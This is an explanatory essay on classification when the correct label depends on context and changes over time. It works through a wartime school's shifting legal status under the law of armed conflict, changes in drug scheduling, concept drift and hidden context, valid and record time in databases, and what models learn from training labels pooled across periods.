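# Classification when the correct answer depends on context and changes over time

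## Why the correct label for the same thing can change

Classification is the task of assigning a thing to one of a set of categories. The correct category often stays the same, as it does for a photograph of a cat, but sometimes it depends on the date. A hypothetical school on the edge of a town at war shows how this can happen. On 1 March teachers hold lessons there, and under the law of armed conflict the school is a civilian object, which nobody may attack. By 1 June the pupils have gone, and soldiers sleep in the classrooms and keep ammunition in the gym. The building is now very probably a military objective, which means that it meets a two-part legal test at that time and a party may attack it. By 1 September the soldiers have left and a medical team treats the wounded in the same rooms, so the building has the special protection that the law gives to hospitals. The outside of the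 building has not changed, so aerial photographs from the three dates look the same.

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a thing, its input, and returns a category, its label. Developers build most classifiers today from training data, a collection of examples that already have labels. They adjust the program until its labels match those in the collection as often as possible, then use it on new inputs. The trained program's output depends only on its input. Given the same photograph three times, it returns the same label three times, so it can be right about the school on one date at most. More photographs or a better program would not help, because the picture doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the three dates.

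What the correct label does depend on fits in one line:

y = R_v(s_t)

The school is the entity to classify. Its state, s_t, is the set of facts about it at time t that affect the label. R_v is the rule version, meaning the wording of the law or policy in force during a given period, and y is the correct label. This kind of label is a status. The entity has it because a rule applies to its current facts, and can lose it if the rule or those facts change. Context is any fact other than the entity's appearance that helps determine its status, such as its location, its purpose or its use, including who sleeps in the classrooms.

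### Facts, rules and corrections

Suppose a council charges extra tax on vacant houses, and a family moves into one of them. The house is no longer vacant, although the council has not changed its bylaw. The state of the house, s_t, has changed under the same rule, R_v. The council therefore needs to recheck only that house, not the bylaw or the entries for the rest of the street. Last year's bill still stands because the house was empty then.

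A change of rule can change the correct label even when the thing itself stays the same. MGM-15 is a synthetic relative of 7-hydroxymitragynine, a compound found in the kratom plant. *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a temporary order from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, put MGM-15 into schedule I, the strictest class of controlled drug, from 26 August 2026. A jar of it in a warehouse held the same molecules on 25 and 26 August, although its correct label changed. No chemist has to test the jar again, but somebody has to apply the new version of the rule to every stored case it might affect, which could be thousands of cases in one morning. The order lapses on 26 August 2028 unless the agency extends it or makes it permanent. Anyone who keeps an inventory therefore knows two years ahead when to check again, and changes of fact rarely come with that much notice.

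Sometimes only our knowledge changes. A bus company gives a free pass to people aged 65 and over. It refuses one to a passenger born in 1956 because its records give her birth year as 1965. In 2026 she brings her birth certificate, which shows that she has qualified since 2021, under the same rule throughout. The state on record, ŝ_t, has changed, while s_t and R_v have not. The company has to correct the entry back to the beginning, not just from today, and revisit the decisions it based on the error, including five years of fares.

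Confusing these cases leads to mistakes. If a company treats the birth certificate as information about the present, it keeps the money it overcharged. A council that retrains its classifier to count all similar-looking houses as occupied because one family moved in will mislabel the ones that are still empty.

The causes can also occur together. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an order that moved marijuana products under a state medical licence, and FDA-approved products containing marijuana, into schedule III, a less strict class. The order changes the rule and also makes the label depend on a licence, which no laboratory test of the product can detect. Two jars of the same flower can fall into different classes because only one seller has the licence. An inventory that doesn't record licences can't be relabelled under the new rule until someone collects that information.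 Once the rule is in force, gaining or losing a licence can change the label without any further change of rule.

### Drift and the missing input

Machine-learning researchers usually approach the subject through streams of cases. They treat each case as a draw from a probability distribution over inputs X and labels y, and they call a change in that distribution concept drift. The distribution splits into two factors:

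P(X, y) = P(X) · P(y | X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | X) is how probable each label is given the input. Real drift is a change in P(y | X) over time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts illness from symptoms. When a new strain appears, the same symptoms point to a different disease. Virtual drift is a change in P(X) while P(y | X) stays the same. The paper's example is a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data.

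The term "virtual drift" has not always been used this way. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* that it first meant a change in P(X) that forces an update of the model, and that later writers used it for changes in P(y) or P(X | y) that leave P(y | X) unchanged. In their own practical test, drift is virtual if the inputs already seen keep their old labels. Virtual drift can still make a model less accurate. The model may have learned only a rough boundary in a thinly sampled region of the input space, so it makes more errors when most new cases come from that region, even though no correct answer has changed.

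One can detect virtual drift from the inputs alone, but detecting real drift typically requires fresh labels (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*). In the school's case, the photographs look the same while the labels change, so a monitor that uses only the photographs will never detect the change.

The law has stayed the same, even though the relation between school buildings and their labels appears to have changed. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) explains that what looks like a change of rule may be a fixed rule with an input missing. The paper calls this missing input a hidden context, meaning a variable that affects the label but that the learner does not receive. For example, "mild weather" means a different temperature in Siberia than in Central Africa,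 so someone who heard the phrase without knowing the place would think its meaning kept changing. The paper's technical example is a program Kubat had built to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. The program received only the lengths of the queues for processors and disks. Whether a given queue meant "overloaded" depended on how much memory, processor time and disk access the mix of jobs needed, and the program did not receive that information. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* adds two more familiar examples, lighting in image recognition and accents in speech recognition.

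The arithmetic is short. Let x be the input that the model receives and h the hidden context. Then

P_t(y | x) = Σ_h P(y | x, h) · P_t(h | x)

The first term under the sum is the rule, which does not depend on t. Any change over time comes from the second term, the share of cases in which each hidden value holds. Suppose that soldiers occupy 1 in 100 schools of a certain type before the front reaches a region and 30 in 100 afterwards, and that every occupied school meets the legal test. For a model that receives only photographs, the probability of "military objective" given a photograph of such a school rises from 0.01 to 0.30. This is real drift, and from the data alone one could not tell it from a change in the law. If the model also receives an input for whether soldiers are inside, the drift becomes virtual, because occupied schools were military objectives before and still are, and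 only their number has grown. The kind of drift therefore depends on what the model receives as well as on what happened in the world, which may be why examples in the literature can be hard to classify. Khan and Sadaoui use credit-card fraud to show both kinds occurring at once, and class holiday spending habits as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual, but one could argue for the reverse just as easily.

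Formally, any change of rule can be handled this way by making the rule version itself an input, R(s_t, v), so that the rule never changes. But a missing input helps only if somebody can obtain it and the model can work out what follows from it, and no number of labelled jars from 2025 would have let anyone derive the order on MGM-15. The usual alternative is to relearn from recent cases, but Widmer and Kubat cite theoretical work showing that no learner can keep up if the changes are unrestricted. In the extreme case, the correct label flips at random after every example. When a hidden context behaves like that, supplying it as an input is the only option left to try.

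Drift is also a property of populations. If one school in ten thousand changes hands, P(y | x) shifts by a hundredth of a percentage point. No statistical monitor will detect that shift, even though somebody may be about to bomb that school.

### Why appearance is not enough

In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) gives the general form of a status as "X counts as Y in context C". A certain piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States, though nothing in its physics or chemistry makes it one. Searle tells a parable about a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but people still treat the line as a boundary they may not cross. The stones keep people out only because everyone accepts that they mark the limit, whereas the wall did so because it was hard to climb.

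Searle's dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown. The same light reaches the dog's eyes and Searle's, so better eyesight would not help the dog, and a sharper satellite camera would not help a classifier for the same reason. The correct label is still not a matter of taste. Searle argues that statuses exist because people accept them, but a person who denies that the bill is money is mistaken, and a classifier can be mistaken in the same way.

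An entity's appearance can fail to settle its label for two reasons. The deciding fact may be physical but out of view, like ammunition stored in a school gym, which a sensor in the right place could find. Or the fact may leave no physical trace in the entity. No examination of medical marijuana would reveal whether the seller has a licence, so better instruments would not help.

Societies get around the problem with what Searle calls status indicators, such as uniforms, wedding rings and passports. The emblem on a hospital roof serves a similar purpose. A classifier that relies on indicators will do well as long as they match the current statuses, but they don't always. In an example Searle borrows from the economist Hernando de Soto, many people in countries such as Egypt hold land that everyone around them recognises as theirs, but no bank will lend against it because the holders have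 no deed. An indicator can also outlast the status, as when a clinic moves out and leaves its emblem on the roof.

One status can also depend on another. In Searle's example, certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as entering into a contract. The marijuana order has the same structure, since a state's rules determine who has a licence and the product's federal class depends on the licence. So s_t may itself contain statuses, each with its own rule and version, and a change in a state's licensing law can change a federal label even when no federal rule has changed.

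Looking up a thing's status can still give the wrong label, because the record may not match the status. In *The Construction of Social Reality: An Exchange*, Barry Smith objected to Searle's remark that money might be a blip on a computer disk. Smith argued that the blip only represents money, since nobody can buy anything with it, and that Searle had confused a thing with the records of it. Searle draws the same distinction in the 2006 article, comparing such records to the symbols used in blindfold chess, which perform all the functions of the pieces without being pieces.

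### When a fact held and when somebody recorded it

A record can differ from the fact it describes, so each needs its own date. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson et al., 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when it is true in the reality that the database models. Record time, which the glossary calls transaction time, is the time during which the fact is current in the database and a user can retrieve it. Record time cannot lie in the future, and nobody may alter it afterwards, but valid time can lie in the future. For example, a clerk could enter today that the order on MGM-15 runs until August 2028.

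Suppose a register of buildings includes the school. The soldiers moved in on 10 April, and a clerk recorded this on 2 May. The soldiers left on 20 August, the medical team arrived on 25 August, and the clerk recorded both changes on 15 September.

| Date | Use of the building | Use on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | School | School |
| 20 April | Barracks | School |
| 1 June | Barracks | Barracks |
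| 1 September | Hospital | Barracks |
| 16 September | Hospital | Hospital |

On 20 April and 1 September the register holds a stale record, meaning one that was once correct but no longer is. The September error is more dangerous because anyone who relies on the register that day will mistake a hospital for a barracks.

Now suppose that on 1 October a dated video shows that the soldiers had arrived on 3 April. Overwriting the old date would destroy the evidence of what the register contained before, so a clerk who keeps both times closes the old entry and adds a new one, with a valid time that starts on 3 April and a record time that starts on 1 October. The register then shows that the building was a barracks on 5 April but was listed as a school at the time. An investigator needs the first fact to decide whether a judgment made on 5 April was correct, and the second to decide whether the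 person who made it could have known better. Judgments from before 3 April stand, but those that relied on the entry "school" between 3 April and 2 May need to be reviewed.

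## How a school becomes a military objective and stops being one

The clerk's register shows how people used the school, but use is only one of the facts that affect its legal status. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies only if its "nature, location, purpose or use" contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising all or part of it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Every other object is civilian. The Protocol had 174 parties by 2023. The United States is not one of them, but the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats the definition as customary law, which binds states that never ratified the treaty.

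Written as a procedure, the test is:

M_t = (N_t ∨ L_t ∨ P_t ∨ U_t) ∧ A_t

M_t is true if the object is a military objective at time t. N, L, P and U stand for nature, location, purpose and use, and each is true if that feature of the object makes an effective contribution at that time. A_t is true if attacking the object at that time would offer a definite military advantage. The symbols ∨ and ∧ mean "or" and "and", so M_t is true when at least one term inside the brackets is true and A_t is also true. Otherwise, the object is civilian.

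"Effective" is a fairly low bar. Schmitt (2026) writes in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that the object must have a real link to the enemy's military action, not a remote or speculative one. But the object need not be indispensable or directly tied to combat. Military action includes supply and logistics, so a building where soldiers sleep would normally qualify.

### What an attacker can see and what has to be inferred

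"Use" means what people are doing with the object now. Some of this is visible from outside, such as army trucks in the playground or sentries at the gate. To determine what the rooms contain, and for whom, an attacker usually has to rely on intercepted messages, informants or guesswork. Schmitt discusses Ukrainian strikes on warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. President Zelensky justified the strikes by saying that the warehouses supplied components for drone production. If he was right, their use made an effective contribution, but an aerial picture would not show whether the parcels inside were for hobbyists or for the army. The test applies to each object separately, so a finding about one warehouse does not settle the status of another.

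The amount of civilian use makes no difference at this step. A power plant that supplies a command post makes an effective contribution to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes.

Purpose means the use that the enemy intends to make of an object later. An attacker can't observe that intention and has to infer it from evidence, such as an intercepted order that assigns the school to a battalion. Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object that way. Worst-case assumptions are not enough, and neither is the possibility that someone could convert the building to military use.

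Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, read the word more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They argue that states have long treated some civilian infrastructure as a legitimate target because of its design or latent military potential, and that a data centre or a 3D printer could qualify before any army has used it. Their examples are machines and satellites, and they warn against presuming that these are targetable. For schools, a test of latent potential would be too broad, since almost any building with a kitchen and a large hall can house soldiers.

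An object's military importance is harder to judge than its location because importance depends on where each army plans to go. The standard example is a bridge whose loss would cut off the enemy's supplies. A school could in principle become a military objective in the same way if it stood on a mountain pass that one side needed to control.

Nature is the easiest criterion to judge from an image. A fighter aircraft or an air-defence battery has a military character even when it is idle, and *Chapter 4* of a Government of Canada handbook for its soldiers includes military bases in this category. Schmitt holds that civilian infrastructure can never qualify by nature, and that qualification by nature is permanent, whereas qualification by use or purpose can lapse.

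A barracks that an army has handed over to the education ministry for use as a school is no longer a military objective, even if its military nature is permanent. The test also requires the building to contribute effectively to military action. *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (Jourdan, 2026) gives the example of a fortress that has become a museum, which no longer makes that contribution. The same is true of the converted barracks, even if its perimeter wall and watchtowers still look military from the air.

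### The advantage at the time

To judge the second condition, an attacker has to predict how what the enemy could do would differ if the object were gone, and no sensor can measure that difference. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, judges at the International Criminal Court held that commanders who want to target civilian objects of unclear nature must determine the advantage for each one, and that a merely potential advantage does not count. Alcala and Nasu describe a server that stores sensitive military imagery. It may well contribute to military action, but destroying it might gain the attacker nothing if the same files exist elsewhere.

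The advantage must also be military. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission reasoned that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a war. Schmitt rejects this because it would remove the word "military" from the test. Bombing a school to make the other side negotiate would then meet the test, even if no soldier had ever used the school.

The phrase "in the circumstances ruling at the time" allows an object to regain civilian status. According to Schmitt, a former civilian object becomes civilian again when its military use has ended and there is no reasonable basis for concluding that the enemy will use it for military purposes. The change can happen without an announcement and without the attacker knowing of it.

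### Doubt, verification and cancellation

An attacker often can't tell whether soldiers are inside a building. Article 52(3) covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, places of worship and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, but Britain interprets it as requiring substantial doubt. The presumption covers only present use, so a claim that the enemy is about to move in has to meet the standard for purpose instead.

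A criminal court uses a different default. In Dario Kordić's case, the appeals chamber of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the presumption governs how soldiers should behave, while at trial the prosecution must prove that the object was civilian. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal's judges required proof that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim to be a combatant. A commander can therefore attack a civilian object without being guilty of a crime, so an acquittal is poor evidence for labeling a building a military objective.

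Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, so a unit under fire has to do less than a planner who has a week. The duties continue after a commander approves the strike. The attacker must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose that a commander approves a strike on a school in the morning because soldiers are there, and a drone operator sees the last army trucks drive away an hour before the strike. The attacker now has to find out whether any soldiers remain.

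### The American position

The first edition of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, from 2015, denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and could encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians. Since July 2023, the Manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Manual gives the department's interpretation, which is not necessarily that of the US government as a whole.

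How much protection this gives depends on what it takes to "indicate" something. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on the new text, explains that the Manual sets no fixed standard of evidence. A commander needs an honest and genuine belief, and must exercise reasonable professional judgment given factors such as the time available and the risks to civilians and friendly forces. Speculation is not enough, but some doubt does not rule out an attack.

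The commentary quotes Nasu and Sean Watts, who object that the treaty's presumption applies only once doubt arises, while the Manual's seems to apply from the start and so requires soldiers to treat their whole environment as civilian until they learn otherwise. On that reading, the Manual is stricter than the treaty. The difference may be small in practice, because under the Manual a commander who reasonably believes that soldiers occupy a school can attack it despite some remaining doubt. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, calls the changes significant as an interpretation of law but confusing to implement.

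The Manual also covers buildings that soldiers and civilians use at the same time, often called "dual-use" objects. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* that international law has no such category, although militaries often justify attacks on schools and hospitals by claiming that militants use them. The Manual has no intermediate category either, so an object that meets the test is a military objective and no longer civilian, however many civilians depend on it.

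Two other passages widen the definition, as Mark Lattimer explains in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026). Under one, "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives", so a crate of mortar rounds in a classroom could change the status of the whole building. The other describes purpose as "intended or possible use in the future". Read literally, "possible" would let almost any school meet the first half of the test, although the attacker would still have to show a definite advantage.

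The department also counts contributions to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exports that pay for the war. Schmitt and most states reject this extension because the link between revenue and military action is too remote. The dispute hardly affects schools, though it matters a great deal for refineries.

### Why hospitals are different

When the medical team moves into the school on 25 August, a second set of rules begins to apply alongside Article 52. A civilian hospital has the same general protection as any civilian object, and it also has special protection if a party to the conflict has authorised and recognised it. The parties must then not attack the hospital or interfere with its work, and must take steps to keep it out of danger.

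The hospital loses its special protection only if someone uses it to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties. Even then, the protection ends only after the enemy has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has gone unheeded.

A hospital's status is also hard to judge from its appearance. A hospital can have armed guards, wounded soldiers in its beds and a pile of rifles taken from them and still be fully protected, because the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol do not count these as harmful acts. Its status can also depend on whether the enemy gave a warning and whether the deadline has passed, which a photograph of the building cannot show. The state s_t of a hospital therefore has to include part of its history.

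Lawyers have tended to assume that a hospital used for harmful acts is also a military objective. A commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes these treaties, finds it "hard to conceive of" an exception, and the committee's 1987 commentary on the Protocol equates the two outright. Jourdan disagrees. In his view the two protections are separate, and an attack is permissible only if the hospital has lost both, each under its own conditions. He offers several cases in which they come apart:

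- A hospital makes its staff hand out leaflets that urge patients to enlist. This helps recruitment and could be a harmful act, but the contribution to military action is too indirect.
- A medical post far from the fighting hides obsolete radios that nobody uses. Hiding them may be a harmful act, but destroying them would bring no military advantage.
- A commander parks a mobile clinic beside an arms depot so that the enemy will hesitate to bomb it. The clinic makes an attack on the depot harder to justify legally, but adds nothing to anyone's military strength.

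In such cases the enemy may not attack, but may search the place or seize equipment, in proportion to the misuse and without endangering patients and staff. These are marginal examples, and firing on the enemy from a hospital would usually meet both tests. The argument still seems right on the wording, because harmful acts can be indirect and need not offer the attacker any definite advantage. A system that stores "lost protection" as a single yes-or-no field would treat the clinic with the leaflets as a target.

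Jourdan also infers from the duty to warn that misuse must already have begun before a hospital loses its special protection, because a warning gives the hospital a chance to stop. An attacker who learns that soldiers will occupy a hospital tomorrow therefore cannot rely on its purpose, meaning its intended future use, as it perhaps could with a school. It is unsettled whether special protection returns when the misuse ends. If it doesn't, a hospital's status can depend on what people did there months ago, although an attacker would still have to show that the hospital is a military objective at the time of the attack.

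### One school on five dates

Take a second hypothetical school, a single building with an east wing and a west wing.

| Date | What happens | Status | Where lawyers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Teachers hold lessons | Civilian object | No real dispute |
| 10 March | Lessons stop, and soldiers sleep in both wings | Military objective, if an attack would offer a definite advantage | Little dispute about the rule |
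| 2 April | The soldiers move into the east wing and store mortar rounds there, while displaced families shelter in the west wing | East wing: military objective | Whether the west wing is one too |
| 20 May | The soldiers leave with their weapons, and the building stands empty | Civilian object, unless there is good evidence that they will return | How much evidence is enough |
| 1 September | Lessons resume | Civilian object, unless there is good evidence of planned military use | What "purpose" covers |

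The school's status could change before the soldiers arrive. If the attacker intercepts a reliable order on 8 March assigning the building to the soldiers, the school may already meet the first condition through its purpose, even while lessons continue. The second condition can fail while the soldiers are still in the area. If they spend one night in the school and leave for good at dawn, a strike at noon would destroy an empty building and give the attacker no military advantage.

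On 2 April the dispute is about whether the building counts as one object or several. Under the majority view, which the US Manual shares, the whole structure is a military objective once any part of it contributes effectively to military action. Schmitt, in the minority, would treat the rest as civilian if the attacker can identify and precisely strike only the part in military use. Both sides would agree that the west wing was civilian if the wings were separate buildings, so under the majority view a connecting corridor can decide its status. Under the minority view, the west wing might be civilian for an air force with precision weapons but part of a military objective for an artillery unit without them. The correct label would then depend on who is attacking as well as on the building and its use.

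From 20 May, any case for treating the school as a military objective depends on its future use. The soldiers have used the school once, and an attacker may fear that they will return. Under Schmitt's standard, that fear is not enough without evidence of an actual plan. An attacker who relied on the Manual's phrase "possible use" could try to justify a strike on much less evidence. The presumption in Article 52(3) applies only to buildings normally used for civilian purposes. One could also argue about whether a school that has been empty for months still qualifies, although it is normal for a school to be empty over the summer.

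When lessons resume on 1 September, no waiting period applies. The pupils' presence doesn't rule out a military purpose, since an army can plan to requisition a school that is in use. But an attacker would need evidence of that plan, and soldiers having slept there in March is weak evidence of what anyone intends in September.

### What the label does not settle

Even on 10 March, when nearly every lawyer would call the school a military objective, an attack on it could be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. That harm includes foreseeable effects beyond the school. If a strike on soldiers in the school would also cut the power to a nearby hospital, the attacker has to count the patients who would probably die as a result.

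The attacker must also take precautions, which include considering other targets, weapons and tactics that would achieve the same military effect with less risk to civilians. The timing of an attack can also reduce that risk. Schmitt notes that whoever planned the Wildberries strikes may have chosen the early morning because fewer civilians would be present, and approves of the choice if that was the reason.

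The disagreement about the west wing also affects the proportionality calculation. All sides agree that the families sheltering there count, because civilians keep their protection inside a military objective, but they disagree about whether the classrooms count. After Israel destroyed the Jalaa media building in Gaza in 2021, it argued that Hamas's use of part of the building had made all of it a military objective, which removed the civilian offices from the calculation. Lattimer reports that some other militaries take this approach and that the ICRC does not. Denmark's 2020 manual, which Schmitt quotes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures*, also leaves out damage to the civilian part if the object is effectively indivisible. Under that rule, classifying the whole school as a military objective reduces the civilian damage the attacker has to justify, even though the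 bomb destroys the same classrooms.

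## What a model learns when its training labels come from different times

A developer needs labelled examples to train a program to recognise military objectives, and a large collection takes months or years to assemble. Some of the photographs of schools will date from before the front arrived and some from after. Developers usually pool all the examples regardless of date and look for the model with the smallest total error, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation.

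With enough data, a model trained this way learns an average:

P_pool(y | x) = Σ_t w_t · P_t(y | x)

P_t(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x in period t, and w_t is the share of training cases with input x that come from that period. If the training data contain n_t cases with input x from period t, about n_t · P_t(y | x) of them have label y. Summing these counts over all periods and dividing by the total number of cases with input x gives the weighted average in the formula.

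A training set contains 1,000 photographs of identical-looking schools from each of two periods. Soldiers occupy 20 of the schools in the first period and 300 in the second, and every occupied school meets the legal test for a military objective. Because 320 of the 2,000 schools are military objectives, a model trained on the whole set estimates a 16% chance that any such school is one. That is eight times the true rate in the first period and about half the true rate in the second. If the model labels a school a military objective only when its estimate is above 50%, it will label every school civilian, which is correct for 84% of them but misses all 320 occupied schools.

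Pooling distorts the model's estimate of how common occupation is, but the model misses individual occupied schools because the photograph doesn't show who is inside. A model trained only on the second period would estimate a 30% chance of occupation, which is still below the 50% threshold, so it would miss all 300 of that period's occupied schools. Lowering the pooled model's threshold to 10% would not help either, because it would then classify all 2,000 schools as military objectives, 1,680 of them wrongly.

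The weights can also mislead because they depend on who collected the data. If most photographers leave when the front arrives, the second period might contribute only 100 photographs, 30 of which show occupied schools. The pooled estimate then falls to 4.5%, even though the war has not changed.

### What the missing fact is worth

Let h be the hidden context, here whether soldiers are inside. The average becomes

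P_pool(y | x) = Σ_h P(y | x, h) · Σ_t w_t · P_t(h | x)

Only the share of occupied schools differs between the periods, so P(y | x, h) is the same in each. If the developer adds h to the input, the model learns this probability however the periods are weighted, and old examples are as useful as new ones.

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) shows that the largest possible reduction in a model's error from adding the year to its input equals the conditional mutual information, which is how much the year reduces uncertainty about the answer once the rest of the input is known. For the two periods above, uncertainty about a school's label is 0.63 bits without a date, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing the period reduces it to 0.51 bits, and knowing whether soldiers are inside reduces it to zero.

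*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) sorts drift into five types by cause, four of which can change P(y | x). In its medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If patients become sicker on average, treated patients may recover less often even though the treatment works as well as before. Without records of severity, observational data can't show that the treatment's effect stayed the same. A model may then adapt to the change in patients as if the treatment had changed.

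A partial substitute for the missing fact can help. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) compared methods on eight tables of real data, including one on who receives food stamps in US states with different eligibility rules. XGBoost, an ordinary method trained on data pooled across environments, averaged 69.9% accuracy in unfamiliar environments when it received only variables that plausibly cause the outcome, and 77.0% when it received all available variables. Two methods designed to find relationships that hold in every environment reached 64.9% and 63.1% with the same full set. Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that the extra variables contain information about hidden ones. The environments in the food-stamp data are places, not periods, so the result applies to dates only by analogy. Such indirect information is also ambiguous. For example, a school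 that uses more electricity at night may house soldiers or refugees.

### Adding the date

The simplest remedy is to attach a date to every example, so that the model can learn 2% for the first period and 30% for the second. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) found that trends and cycles in the raw data fade inside neural networks trained on tables. Adding time as an input, encoded as a Fourier series (a sum of waves of different lengths), improved the networks' predictions for later periods. This encoding suits patterns that repeat, such as demand that rises every December, but the military occupation of schools does not follow a yearly cycle.

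A model trained on dated text may not learn to use the dates. Zhao and Zhu generated biographies of 25,000 invented people, whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained models on the same dated sentences in two orders. When each person's records came in chronological order, neighbouring records usually gave the same employer, so using the year hardly reduced the model's error. This model answered well about the years it had seen last and poorly about the rest. When the records came in random order, the same person appeared with different employers close together, and only the year determined which employer was correct. This model answered well about every period.

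Models trained on records in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact than models trained in random order. Shuffling the old records and keeping the recent ones in order preserved the history and still reduced the steps by 16% to 44%.

For the schools, though, even a model that uses the date perfectly can learn from it only the share of schools occupied in each period. It can't use the date to identify which 30 schools in a hundred are occupied, or to give a reliable answer for a period that the training data did not cover.

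### Pairs that differ in one fact

A developer could instead build the examples in pairs. The same photograph appears twice, once with the entry "soldiers inside" and the label "military objective", and once with "no soldiers inside" and the label "civilian". Because the two photographs are identical, the model can reduce its error only by using the entry. In a dataset without such pairs, occupied schools might tend to have damaged roofs, and a model could label many photographs correctly from the roofs alone.

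Zhao and Zhu's shuffled biographies resemble training data with labels from different times, since two records of one person may differ only in the year and the employer. The results are encouraging, but the sentences came from about fifty templates per attribute, and the largest model trained from scratch had 682 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

If the entry is missing when the model is in use, the model can only guess, because it was trained on pairs that give the same photograph opposite labels. The pairs also make half of the schools in the training data occupied, which matters when the entry is unreliable. Suppose the entry comes from an informant who is right 90% of the time, whether or not soldiers are there. Among the balanced pairs, a report of soldiers is correct in 90% of cases. In a period when soldiers occupy 2% of schools, it is correct in only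 15.5%, because false alarms from the many empty schools outnumber the true reports. A developer has to correct for the real rate, which also changes over time.

Whoever builds the pairs must also know which fact determines the correct label. Pairs of examples describing jars of marijuana, if written before the order of April 2026, would have taught a model to ignore the seller's licence, which the order then made decisive.

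A model can also learn the contrast too well and change labels that should stay the same. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses paired questions to test for this, though not to train models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. Each pair asks which province a place belongs to, once with a date after the reform and once without. Some pairs concern places whose province kept its name. Adding the date led the language models Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to assign some of these places to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on such places fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. A training set of pairs would therefore need some in which a fact changes but the label does not.

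### Extrapolating a trend

In temporal domain generalization, as *FreKoo++* (2026) defines it, a learner receives labelled data from periods 1 to T and must produce a model that works in period T + 1, without seeing any data from that period. A harder version requires a model for any future time. One method, described in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025), is to train an expert model for each past period, forecast how close the future period will be to each of them, and average the experts based on those forecasts.

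Predicting how the boundary between classes will move can work very well when the trend is regular. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a test in which a classifier must tell apart two crescents of points. The crescents rotate together by 18 degrees each period, completing a full circle in 20 periods. After training on 15 of them, a method called LoTiC predicted the boundary for the remaining five with over 97% accuracy, while the boundary predicted by a competing method stopped turning. On handwritten digits that rotate in the same way, LoTiC made about half as many errors as the best alternative.

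Real data rarely come with a known path like this. The 2022 benchmark Wild-Time collected real shifts over time, but Cai and Ye object that it treats the periods as separate domains and so neglects the continuity between them. *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization* (2025) adds that most methods assume small steps or smooth change, and proposes a way to capture long cycles as well.

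Neither assumption is safe for the schools. The share rose 28 points, from 2% to 30%, and another rise of that size would bring it to 58%. That is above the threshold, so the classifier would call every school of this type a military objective. If the front has meanwhile moved away and the share has fallen back to 2%, the classifier would be wrong about 98 of every 100 schools. A forecast of the share could still help somebody decide how many schools to inspect. Changes of law often have no earlier trend to extend. For example, the labels of MGM-15 before 26 August 2026 showed no drift towards schedule I.

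### Why language models often give the old answer

A language model learns to predict the next word in its training text, which spans many years and comes in large part from the web. The pooled formula also applies here, with w_t as the share of the relevant text that comes from each period. A 2015 article naming the minister at the time may still be online, and an office holder who served for ten years has probably left more text than one who started last spring. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether a model will recall it. If a model gives 60% of its probability to the old minister and 40% to the new one, and always outputs the more likely name, it will never output the new minister's name.

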